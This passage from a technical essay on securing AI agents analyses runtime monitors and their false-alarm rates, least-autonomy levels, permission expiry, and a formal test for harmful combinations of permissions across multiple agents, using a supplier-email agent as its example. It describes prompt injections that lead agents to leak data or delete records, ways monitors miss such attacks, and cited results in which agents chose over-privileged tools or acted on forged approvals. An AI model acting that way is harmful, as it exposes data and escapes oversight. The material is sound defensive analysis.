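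Xiao and colleagues did better on AgentDojo with task-specific rules that block an action if its target first appeared in a tool's output and is not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, these rules cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with 0.8% false positives. However, some of the legitimate targets came from the benchmark's own solutions. A company would have to compile such a list itself, as the supplier agent's policy does with the addresses on file. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted the agent to give the user a wrong answer.

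The two research groups reached very different results on R-Judge. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe runs, and 97.0% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. Much of the difference is probably because ContrAgent's rules came from the benchmark's own list of risks and the five general rules did not. Many unsafe runs in R-Judge involve bad advice or disclosures in ordinary prose, which rules about the order of calls cannot detect.

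Speed was not a problem in either study. ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds to check a call, and MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events a second.

### Anomaly scores and their false alarms

Many companies have no written procedure for an agent's work. They can instead train a statistical model on ordinary runs and look for departures from them. One common method estimates the probability of each action given the actions before it:

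score(aₜ) = −log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The monitor gives less likely actions higher scores and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. If the supplier agent normally makes one or two queries per email, a run with 400 queries gets a high score even if nobody has thought of a rule against it. The SANS and AWS guidance advises collecting ordinary runs for at least 30 days before tuning the alarms.

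False alarms add up over a long run. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a run of *n* harmless steps triggers at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 0.1% per step sounds low, but its effect depends on the length of the run:

| Steps in the run | Runs with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
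| 500 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

This monitor's false-alarm rate would be tolerable for the supplier agent, which needs about five steps to answer an email, but not for a coding agent that works for 500 steps, at least if each alarm stopped the agent. To keep false alarms to 1% of 500-step runs, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 50,000 steps. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because an unusual but legitimate task produces many unusual steps, so fewer runs would trigger an alarm, but those runs would trigger many.

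A model that scores only the order of calls also misses the payment history sent to the wrong supplier, because the agent makes the same calls in the same order as in a correct run.

### Classifiers for whole trajectories

A trajectory classifier gives one verdict on a run, or on the part completed so far, instead of scoring each step separately. If it judges only finished runs, it can raise at most one false alarm per run, but by then the email has already been sent. If it judges the run again after every step, false alarms accumulate as they do when steps are scored separately. Successive verdicts are closely related, however, so the formula for independent steps overestimates this accumulation.

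*Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small neural network that reads an agent's actions in order. It reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests and took 32 milliseconds per check. Language models used as judges scored up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. Checking a 500-step run after every step would add 16 seconds with the small network and about five or six minutes with a language model.

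An F1 score does not show how many harmless runs a classifier would flag at a real company. If half the runs in a test are faulty, a classifier that finds 94% of them and is right in 94% of its alarms has an F1 score of 0.94 but wrongly flags 6% of the normal runs. Where harmful runs are as rare as leaks, most of the classifier's alarms would be false.

*TrajAD* (2026) aims to detect both that a run went wrong and at which step. If the classifier detects an error at step *t*, the harness stops before step *t* + 1, returns to the state after step *t* − 1 and tries again, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the whole task. This works for edits to a file or a draft, but it does not undo a sent email or a bank transfer, so those actions have to be checked before the agent makes the call.

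How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. According to Help Net Security, the SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. That makes sense for a hard limit such as 20 records a day. But a circuit breaker triggered by an anomaly score with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would interrupt about two in five harmless 500-step runs. A milder response is to let the agent keep reading and drafting but require a clerk's approval for each message it sends during the rest of the run.

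## Least autonomy as a design principle

When a clerk has to approve each message, the supplier agent keeps all its permissions but can no longer send messages on its own. Least autonomy is the principle of building such limits into an agent from the start, instead of imposing them after an alarm.

### From excessive agency to least agency

Least autonomy extends Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes lists of the main security risks in software, took the idea further by including "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, explains in *Agentic Security* that these applications gain agency through tools and plugins, and that an agent uses the result of each tool call to choose the next.

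The second step was the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December with contributions from more than 100 experts. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to go deeper into agent security. The new term, least agency, is a rule for designing a system, whereas excessive agency is a fault that an auditor might find in a finished one. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), least agency means giving agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks."

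The difference between the new rule and least privilege is less clear. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists least agency and least privilege for tools as separate items among OWASP's remedies for tool misuse. But the example that Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* takes from OWASP's document concerns only permissions: "read-only queries for databases, no send/delete rights for email summarizers."

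### Agency and autonomy as separate settings

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* uses clearer terms. It defines agency as "the scope of actions an AI system is permitted and enabled to take" and autonomy as how far the system can decide and act without human intervention. By these definitions, OWASP's "least agency" mainly limits autonomy, so "least autonomy" is the less confusing name.

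A company can set the two independently:

- **High agency, low autonomy.** An agent can use every function of the accounting system, but a clerk must approve each call.
- **Low agency, high autonomy.** An agent can only look up payment dates, but it does so at any hour without asking anyone.

The first agent is safe only while the clerk reads the requests carefully, whereas the second can do little damage even if an attacker takes complete control of it.

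AWS nevertheless sorts agents into four scopes in which agency and autonomy rise together. Its example is an agent that arranges meetings:

1. The agent finds times when everyone is free, and a person books the meeting.
2. The agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once a person approves.
3. A person asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without further approval.
4. The agent learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without anyone asking.

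Neither of the two accounting agents fits this scale. A company that chose a single scope for an agent would overlook the combination of few permissions and a lot of freedom, which suits much routine work.

### Authority that several agents add up to

The term has a second meaning in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026), which covers the authority that emerges when several agents' permissions combine. Suppose the supplier agent cannot read the notes on fraud reviews but can ask a reporting agent for a summary of any supplier's file. The reporting agent can read the notes but cannot write to outsiders. A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately would probably approve both, yet together they can tell Hartmann about the fraud review.

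Parisel adds that an agent may have influence over data it cannot read, for instance because it can approve another agent's access. Requiring a clerk to approve every email limits autonomy in the first sense, while forbidding the reporting agent to answer the supplier agent's questions about reviews limits it in the second.

Zeltser's rule for delegation is that an agent may not use another agent to do anything it could not do itself. For example, an agent that may draft messages but not send them may not get a draft sent by passing it to an agent that can. Separate logins do not enforce this rule, because the second agent would send the message with its own valid login.

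### A level for each kind of action

Zeltser wrote the matrix for security teams, but it can describe an agent in any department. It has five levels of autonomy, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does all the work |
| L1, advisory | The AI recommends and drafts; a person performs every action |
| L2, supervised | The AI performs an action after a person approves it |
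| L3, conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits; a person handles exceptions |
| L4, independent | The AI acts alone; a person reviews its actions afterwards |

Authority increases most between L2 and L3, because L3 is the first level at which the AI acts without approval for each action.

An agent does not have one level for everything. It has a separate level for each of five classes of action, which differ in how much a mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it:

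| Class | What the agent does | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looks up data | Nothing changes, but the agent may expose sensitive data |
| Write | Makes a change that it can reverse in the same system | The agent can restore the earlier state once someone notices |
| Send | Communicates with anyone outside the team that runs it | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Commits money, credits or computing quota | The money may be gone before anyone looks |
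| Delete | Removes something that only a saved copy or rebuilding can bring back | The loss may be permanent |

Isolating a computer from the network is a Write because the same security product can reconnect it, but killing a process is a Delete because the contents of its memory can't be restored. A company that let an agent carry out the two standard EDR responses would therefore need to assign them separate levels.

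A Delete with a backup still counts as a Delete rather than a Write, because the backup may be missing when someone needs it. But the backup can justify a higher level of autonomy. Zeltser describes an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. If it moves them to a quarantine instead of erasing them, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, and the company can let the agent handle routine removals alone.

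When an action belongs to several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. The supplier agent's fetch_url is both a Read and a Send, because the web address it requests can carry account numbers to a stranger.

For an agent that reads untrusted material such as inbound email, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for every class in which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. Where that is impractical, the company should tighten the agent's limits, such as which destinations it can reach or how much it can spend.

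**Earning a higher level.** In one of the matrix's sample entries, an agent needs an analyst's approval to isolate a computer. After three months of accurate isolations, it may isolate up to five workstations per incident by itself when it is highly confident there is an intruder. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for requiring approval again. The numbers in the samples are invented, and Zeltser reports no trial of the method.

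A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 300 decisions without an error, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an agent's error rate is still about 1%. The record covers only the conditions the agent has met, so three months of handling ordinary supplier emails without error would be poor evidence of what it does when one contains a well-written prompt injection.

### Permissions that end with the task

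If an agent keeps a permission after finishing the task that required it, anyone who later hijacks the agent can use that permission. The supplier agent's policy gate already avoids this for invoice records, because each run can reach only the records of the supplier who wrote in.

The decision to allow a level of autonomy should expire too, after months rather than minutes. Each job's entry in the matrix has an expiry date and names a person who answers for the agent's actions. If that person does not renew the entry in time, every class above L2 drops to L2. A clerk must then approve even the agent's lookups, which gives the company a reason to renew promptly or retire the agent. The company should also reconsider the decision when the model is updated, because the agent earned its level with the old version.

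According to Zeltser, few of the products that agents connect to can require approval for one class of action while letting another run freely. Outlook is a partial exception because it grants permission to send mail separately from permission to read and change it.

### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

SANS and AWS warn against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Under a similar rule from Meta, the "Rule of Two", an agent can have two of these three capabilities but not all of them.

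A company can easily check the rule against a list of the agent's tools, without estimating how often injections succeed. The rule covers theft better than other harm. An agent that reads untrusted email and can delete public records, but cannot write to anyone, has only one of the three capabilities. A hidden instruction in an email could still make it delete the records. It could also delete them by mistake, without reading any untrusted content. Zeltser's rule for untrusted material is broader because it restricts every action that is costly or hard to reverse.

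A company can also satisfy the three-capability rule on paper by splitting the work between two agents. If the agent that reads email can pass free text to the one that reads the database and sends replies, that text can carry an injected instruction. Together, the two agents then have all three capabilities, although neither has all three alone.

### The supplier agent reconfigured

The company can now rebuild the supplier agent, starting with the data. It changes query_invoices to return only the invoice number, amount, status and payment date, and only for the supplier whose email started the run. The agent can no longer read bank details or internal notes. The company also removes fetch_url. An ordinary program checks the couriers' sites every hour and stores delivery dates with the invoices, so the agent can still answer questions about parcels.

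Next, the company replaces send_mail with two narrower tools. With send_status, the model chooses an invoice, and ordinary code fills in a standard email with the payment date from the database. The model writes none of the text. With propose_reply, the model writes a reply, which the harness sends only after a clerk approves it.

| Tool | Class and level | Limit | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
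| read_mail | Read, L4 | The message that started the run | End of the run |
| query_invoices | Read, L4 | Four fields, for that message's supplier | End of the run |
| send_status | Send, L3 | One standard email, to the address on file, if the invoice has a payment date | After one email, or at the end of the run |
| propose_reply | Send, L2 | A clerk approves the exact text and recipient | Two working days after the agent writes the draft |

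A clerk changes suppliers' bank details by hand, so Write is at L0. Spend and Delete do not occur in this job. A run lasts ten minutes at most, and the head of accounts reviews the whole configuration every six months.

The agent still reads untrusted email and some private data, but it can no longer send its own words to an outsider unless a clerk agrees, so it no longer has all three dangerous capabilities on its own. The hidden line about bank details cannot make the agent leak them, because the agent has no access to any. Without a clerk's approval, the most harm the line can do is make the agent send the standard email about the wrong invoice, which would still be one of that supplier's own.

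Hartmann's question about a late payment now goes to a clerk, because send_status rejects invoices without a payment date and an invoice on hold has none. Questions about other late invoices without a date also go to a clerk, so the delay does not reveal the fraud review.

Some risk remains. Someone who takes over a supplier's mailbox can learn when the company will pay that supplier. A clerk may also approve a bad draft. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment because an AI assistant wrongly claims to have verified the policy requirements. The clerk should therefore see the invoice record next to the draft, not only the agent's account of it.

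### Two versions from 2026

Scientists, AI developers and government institutes from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their companion report on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles. Under its definition, which is broader than Saltzer and Schroeder's, an agent should have only the capabilities it needs for its current task and context, these should change as the task changes, and any increase should require explicit authorisation.

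The Singapore principle, which is guidance and not an enforceable rule, also divides responsibility among three parties. The agent's developer ties permissions to the task instead of to the agent's lasting identity. The company that uses the agent decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud provider supplies isolated environments. Human oversight is a separate principle, the tenth, so the list separates permissions from supervision much as AWS does.

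Microsoft announced products along these lines in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* describes three parts:

- **Dynamic Permissions** give an agent its own identity and only the authority that an approved task needs. The authority can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. The agent cannot obtain authority that its user lacks, and actions with a greater impact can require a person's approval.
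- **Dynamic Agent Risk** combines signals from the agent's activity, its data, the network and other sources into an assessment that changes as the agent works. When the risk rises, the system can block changes but allow reading, cut off network connections, or stop the agent.
- **Guardian Agents** help security staff find out why the risk changed, and they recommend or apply restrictions.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that processes expenses. If the agent reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated, the system can withdraw its permission to approve expenses but let it continue to review them. This reduces the agent's autonomy for one class of action during a run, without waiting for a quarterly review.

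A permission that expires with the task protects the company even if nobody notices an attack, whereas a restriction that depends on a risk assessment, like Trust3 AI's automatic switch, works only if the assessment changes before the damage is done. Help Net Security gives no detection or false-positive rates for the new features, so their performance is unknown.

Guardian Agents also need limits. An agent that can restrict other agents could halt a company's work if it made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. Microsoft says people keep control of objectives and consequential decisions, but the company using the system must decide which restrictions count as consequential.

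### Whether least privilege already covers it

A sceptic could reply that all of this is ordinary access control under a new name. The supplier agent's propose_reply supports that view, because permission to propose a message is narrower than permission to send one. Zeltser's advice on enforcing L2 for deletions is similar. He recommends revoking the agent's permission to delete and having the email product queue each request until a person approves it.

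Some arguments for a separate principle are also weak. *Least Agency Principle*, an anonymous wiki page, argues that an agent with read access to email can forward messages without further permission. That is untrue of email systems such as Outlook, which grant permission to read and to send separately.

Sotiropoulos argues more convincingly that an agent can cause harm through a sequence of permitted actions that stays "in policy". In one example, a tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary", and an attacker tricks the agent into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them and emails the summary, along with the data, to an outsider. The job requires deleting records and sending summaries, so someone who asked only whether the agent needs each permission would approve both. Asking whether it should be allowed to delete records without confirmation could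 lead to a different answer.

Least autonomy thus mainly adds a question to the design review rather than a new mechanism. The question is still useful, because Hartmann's case passed every permission check in the earlier policy. The reconfigured agent avoids the same problem partly because the company asked which replies the agent should send on its own.

### What counts as the minimum

Neither least privilege nor least autonomy has a unit of measurement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate least privilege for agents.

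Permissions can at least be tested in practice. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* suggests reducing an agent's permissions in a sandbox and checking whether it can still complete its job. If the supplier agent answers a month of old emails correctly without fetch_url, it probably does not need the tool. But if no parcel was lost that month, delivery tracking would look unnecessary too. When two tools do the same job, the company can remove either one but not both, so the minimum set of permissions depends on which it removes first.

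The test does not work for autonomy because requiring a person to approve each step rarely makes a task impossible, only slower and more expensive. Under a literal reading of the principle, almost any office task would therefore need no more than L2 autonomy. A company can apply the principle usefully only after it has decided how quickly it wants the work done and how much staff time it will spend.

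A simple calculation shows what that decision involves. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *h* the loss it would cause, *c* the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of one review. Approval is worth its cost when

p × c × h > r

Suppose one in 2,000 replies that the agent writes in its own words is harmful, each harmful reply costs €5,000, and a clerk catches 80% of them. Review then prevents an average loss of €2.00 per reply, which is more than the €0.70 cost of a minute of the clerk's time. If only one in 100,000 standard emails is harmful, review prevents an average loss of €0.04 per email, which is less than that minute costs. With these invented figures, propose_reply would be at L2 and send_status at L3.

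A company can estimate *p* for ordinary mistakes from past replies, but not for attacks, because attackers choose when to attack and change their methods. Zeltser therefore bases the choice on the blast radius of a wrong action and on whether someone can undo the action faster than the damage spreads, both of which a company can judge without knowing *p*.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

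The supplier agent has a narrow job, but an engineer who asks a coding agent to find out why last night's software build failed cannot list in advance the files and services the agent will need. Giving it access to everything at the start would defeat the purpose of least autonomy.

Alternatively, an agent can start with little authority and gain more during the run. Progent works this way when it holds each expansion of its policy for approval. *Authorization Architectures* describes PAuth, which derives permissions from parts of the user's written request, and AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at every step. According to the survey, it can be unclear how to divide a request into parts, and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

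The model should not decide by itself how much privilege it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which proposes authority that can grow during a task, cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

When nobody can predict what a script will do, Zeltser recommends L2 for every class it could touch, with a person inspecting each run. A developer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day would soon give up inspecting them all. If the agent works in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the project and has no network connection, the company can let it run freely there and require approval only before it copies its changes out.

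In that arrangement, the company needs to know only what the agent can affect, not what it will do. This works for debugging but not for an open-ended task that consists of dealing with outsiders, such as sorting out a series of late deliveries. The agent has to contact couriers and suppliers, and a sandbox cannot undo a message that one of them has read.

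## A formal test for least autonomy across several agents

A sandbox limits what one agent can affect, but agents that work together can do things that none of them could do alone. For example, the supplier agent and the reporting agent could together tell Hartmann about the fraud review. Parisel's theory of least autonomy, a preprint from July 2026, describes how to calculate such combinations from a company's permissions alone, before any agent runs.

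### The distance between two actions

The company first arranges its resources in a tree. Parisel's example has four levels above the individual resources, which are things like a signing key or a queue of requests:

```
Depth 0   Company
Depth 1     Operations
Depth 2       Finance
Depth 3         Market Data, Treasury, Controls
Depth 2       Engineering
Depth 3         Build Security, Production Security
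Depth 2       Compliance
Depth 3         Audit
Depth 1     Corporate
Depth 2       Legal
Depth 3         eDiscovery
```

To compare two actions, the company finds the lowest point in the tree that contains both of their resources. If that point is at depth D, the distance between the actions is

d = 2^−(2D+1) × sensitivity factor

The factor runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive ones, and the more sensitive of the two resources determines it. With a factor of 1.75, the distances are:

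| Location of the two resources | D | 2^−(2D+1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one team | 3 | 1/128 | 0.0137 |
| In two Finance teams | 2 | 1/32 | 0.0547 |
| In Finance and Engineering | 1 | 1/8 | 0.21875 |
| In Operations and Corporate | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |

Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four, while the factor can at most double it. Two highly sensitive resources in different Finance teams (2 × 1/32 = 0.0625) are therefore closer than two ordinary ones in Finance and Engineering (0.125). Parisel proves that, as a result, the distance between two actions is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third action:

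d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c))

For example, if all of an agent's permissions are within 0.05 of one permission, no two of them are more than 0.05 apart.

The formula comes from cloud security. Parisel (2025) used it in *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* to measure how widely a single account in Microsoft's Azure cloud could steal or forge data. The multi-agent theory applies the same distance to pairs of agents.

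### Influence between agents

The theory draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if two things are true:

1. **The agents meet.** Either U can write to a resource that V can read, or the company has set up a communication link between them.
2. **The influence potential is at least θ.** The company chooses this threshold.

When agents meet through a shared resource, the influence potential is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read:

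Φ(U → V) = max d(a, b), where U can write a and V can read b

When a communication link connects two agents, the calculation uses all the actions of both agents, so the link produces either an arrow in each direction or no arrows.

An agent's effective autonomy is the set of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This is a deliberate worst case, because an agent that writes to a queue does not usually control everything the queue's reader can do.

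### The three conditions

A system satisfies least autonomy, in Parisel's sense, if it meets three conditions:

- **A budget for each agent.** No two actions in an agent's effective autonomy may be further apart than a limit the company sets.
- **Explicit permission.** The company must have approved every arrow.
- **No harmful combination.** No pair of agents may fit any of the patterns in the next table.

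| Pattern | What makes the pair harmful |
|---|---|
| Authorisation composition | One agent can approve access to something the other uses, and can also influence that agent |
| Decision manipulation | One agent can influence the agent that approves its access |
| Cross-domain exposure | One agent can influence another, and their effective autonomy covers two areas that the company wants to keep apart |

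Parisel calls these patterns collusion, but they do not require any intent. A mistake or a prompt injection could exploit them just as well.

Approving an arrow satisfies only the second condition. The arrow stays in the graph, so it still counts towards the agents' budgets and can be part of a harmful combination.

### The worked example

Parisel's example has 10 agents and 18 resources. The budget is 0.5, and the threshold θ is 0.21875, which is the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering.

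One agent can write audit evidence, which belongs to Compliance, and read legal holds, which belong to Legal. Compliance is in Operations and Legal is in Corporate, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. The agent exceeds its budget even though it has no contact with any other agent.

Two other agents pass alone and fail together:

| | Authorising agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can write | Wire transfers; a queue of signing authorisations | Nothing |
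| Can read | Nothing | The same queue; the release manifest in Engineering |
| Greatest distance between its own actions | 0.0547 | 0.21875 |
| Greatest distance in its effective autonomy | 0.21875 | 0.21875 |

Both agents are well within the budget of 0.5. But they share a queue, and the distance from wire transfers to the release manifest is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. This equals θ, so an arrow runs from the authorising agent to the release agent. The company has also recorded that an entry in the queue can unlock the manifest. The authorising agent can therefore both influence the release agent and approve its access, which is authorisation composition.

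The example depends on the words "at least θ". Three of its four arrows have an influence potential of exactly θ (0.21875), so a rule requiring more than θ would remove those arrows and both harmful combinations.

The other harmful combination is decision manipulation. A requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue, and a deciding agent uses it to decide whether to release a resource to the requesting agent. The arrow between them exists only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, a permission it doesn't need. If the company removed that permission, the influence potential would fall to 0.0547 and the pair would pass the test. The conflict of interest would remain, because the requesting agent would still supply the evidence for its own request.

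With this threshold, the test misses every such conflict inside a single department, because no distance there can exceed 0.0625. Suppose the notes on fraud reviews belong to one Finance team and the suppliers' mailbox to another. The supplier agent and the reporting agent would have no arrow between them, so the test would not flag the leak to Hartmann. To catch the leak, the company could lower θ to 0.05, give the notes a factor of 1.75, and declare that the notes and the mailbox must stay apart. Parisel proves that lowering θ never removes a harmful combination the test has already found. But a lower θ can add many arrows, each of which needs approval and may push an agent over its budget.

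Parisel's example also leaves much of the theory unused. All its arrows are approved in advance, and it has no communication links or areas that must stay apart.

### A coordinator that talks to every agent

Many multi-agent systems have a coordinator, which collects information from the other agents and tells them what to do next. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes several such systems. Parisel does not work through this case, but the result follows from the definitions.

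Suppose the company adds a coordinator to the ten agents in the example. The coordinator can exchange messages with all of them, and its only permission is to read a task board in Corporate with a sensitivity factor of 1.2. Each of the ten agents uses at least one resource in Operations, so its distance from the task board is at least 1.2 × 1/2 = 0.6. That is above θ, so the coordinator has arrows to and from every agent.

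Every agent can now reach every other agent through the coordinator. All eleven have the same effective autonomy, with a greatest distance of 0.875, and all exceed the budget. This includes an agent that can only read a compliance bulletin, whose greatest distance was zero before the coordinator was added. The two harmful pairs now fit both approval patterns because influence runs in both directions.

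The warning is partly justified because a hijacked coordinator could misdirect any of the agents. But eleven identical scores do not help the company decide what to fix first. Approving the 20 new arrows would not help either, because they would still count towards the budgets. The company would have to remove some communication links, change permissions or raise its limits. A budget of 0.875 would let every agent pass, including the one that failed on its own.

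In practice, an agent's influence depends on its position in the network. In tests on six-agent networks, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was the central agent and 24% when it was one of the outer agents. Parisel's communication links, however, are symmetric.

The result also depends on where the company keeps the task board. If the board were in Finance, four of the ten agents would lose their arrows to and from the coordinator, even though the coordinator would still exchange messages with them. A coordinator with no permissions of its own would presumably have no arrows, because there would be no pair of actions to measure, but it could still pass instructions from a hijacked agent to all the others.

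### What the distance leaves out

Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so an agent that can both read and delete the customer database gets the best possible score if it has no other permissions and no arrows. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves a severity scale for actions to future work. The earlier Azure measure was better in this respect because it doubled the score of an account that could both read and write.

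The theory also cannot represent time or conditional approvals. If a clerk must approve everything an agent sends, the agent gets the same score as one with the same permissions that sends messages freely. A company applying least autonomy in its ordinary sense would mainly want to measure the difference between those two agents.

An agent's result depends on the company's organisation tree, so a reorganisation can change the result without changing the agent's permissions. If Compliance moved from Operations to Corporate, the greatest distance for the agent that reads legal holds and writes audit evidence would fall from 0.875 to 0.21875, and the agent would pass. Parisel's Azure tool, Silhouette, lets a company score accounts on several trees, for example to reflect a merger. According to *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (Parisel, 2025), the tool then uses the smallest distance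 found on any of the trees, and the proven inequality may no longer hold.

Security staff must also supply by hand the sensitivity labels, the communication links, the approved arrows, the areas to keep apart, and a list of which approvals unlock which resources. If they leave an approval off the list, the test cannot find a harmful combination that depends on it. The calculation is easy, since for *n* agents with *m* actions each, it compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs, or about 25 million for 100 agents with 50 actions each. Keeping the inputs accurate as permissions change would be most of the work.

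All of this assumes that one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes this situation from two others, one in which several organisations follow agreed rules and one in which the environment is open and has no central authority. If Hartmann's own agent wrote to the supplier agent, the company could not know the permissions of Hartmann's agent, so it could not place them in its tree.

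### Evidence for and against the approach

Nobody appears to have tested the theory on a working system. Parisel computed the older Azure measure for 1,285 real accounts, but only to compare ways of ranking accounts with equal scores. That study did not examine whether high-scoring accounts caused more damage. Parisel presents the multi-agent theory as a screening method, in which a positive result means a person should review the configuration. It is not known what share of positive results would be false alarms.

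The general idea that permitted actions can combine into a violation has better evidence. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 runs of an agent on a task where each action was allowed. In 22 of them, the agent's actions together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked the combination of actions prevented all the violations. These tests involved a single agent and checked its behaviour as it ran, so they support looking at combinations but not Parisel's particular formula.

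Pandey and colleagues also describe a scheduling assistant that reveals a confidential interview through the free times it chooses to offer. Like the message that could reveal Hartmann's review, this leak can be detected only by comparing several runs. The assistant needs access to the same calendar whether or not it leaks the secret, so Parisel's test would give the same result for an assistant that leaks it and one that doesn't.

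An approved arrow can still lead to unacceptable results. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case with no attacker in which an agent caused harm through an authorised action and a monitor for delegated tasks missed the harm.

The test may also overstate the danger where a policy gate checks approvals. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave agents invalid proof that somebody had approved an action such as a payment. Two models requested the action anyway in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, but a fixed check in the tool blocked every request. Parisel's effective autonomy would include the payment with or without this check. The theory also records only whether one agent can approve another's access. It therefore can't represent the added protection when a payment needs signatures from two of three independent approvers and an attacker must compromise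 two of them.

*AgentCap* (2026) analyses policies before deployment to find any that permit too much or too little. While the agents work, a gateway checks a signed permission for every tool call, and an agent that delegates a task cannot pass on more authority than it has. In controlled tests by the system's developers, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, and in separate scenarios, some with several agents, the system blocked every unauthorised action and allowed all the legitimate ones. Parisel's theory has no comparable results.

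## What limits on autonomy cost in useful work

A company could pass Parisel's test by removing permissions until its agents could do almost nothing. To decide where to stop, it has to compare the harm a limit prevents with the work it prevents. For each level of autonomy, the comparison is a simple sum:

net benefit = value of finished tasks − expected harm − cost of review and delay

### The sum for the supplier agent

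Suppose the supplier agent drafts 1,000 replies a month in its own words. A finished reply is worth €4, or about six minutes of a clerk's time. One draft in 2,000 would leak something, so a month's drafts contain 0.5 leaks on average. All these figures are invented. The company is choosing among three of Zeltser's levels:

- **L1, advisory.** A clerk checks every fact in the draft and sends the email. The clerk's time and the delay to the supplier cost €2.40 per reply, and the clerk catches 96% of leaks.
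- **L2, supervised.** The clerk reads the draft and approves it. This costs €1.00 per reply, including the delay, and catches 80% of leaks.
- **L3, conditional.** The agent sends the reply itself, so review costs nothing and catches nothing.

The table gives the monthly net benefit in euros if one leak costs *h*.

| Level | Net benefit | h = 1,000 | h = 5,000 | h = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4,000 − 2,400 − 0.02h | 1,580 | 1,500 | 600 |
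| L2 | 4,000 − 1,000 − 0.1h | 2,900 | 2,500 | −2,000 |
| L3 | 4,000 − 0.5h | 3,500 | 1,500 | −21,000 |

L3 is best when a leak costs less than €2,500, L2 when it costs between €2,500 and €17,500, and L1 when it costs between €17,500 and €80,000. Above €80,000, it is best for the clerks to write the replies themselves, assuming they never leak anything.

The calculation uses averages, which suit a company that can absorb an occasional loss. At L2, a leak gets through about once every ten months, so a company that one leak could bankrupt should choose a stricter level than the table suggests. The result also depends heavily on the share of leaks the clerk catches, and the assumed 80% may be far too optimistic.

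### How people handle approval requests

Most data on approvals comes from companies that make coding agents and sell features that reduce approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to approval prompts, and reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

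A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests they read some requests more carefully than others. But they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic commissioned. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approvals with its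 own classifier. Developers at work may do better, but they would have to catch almost six times as many dangerous commands to reach the 80% assumed for L2.

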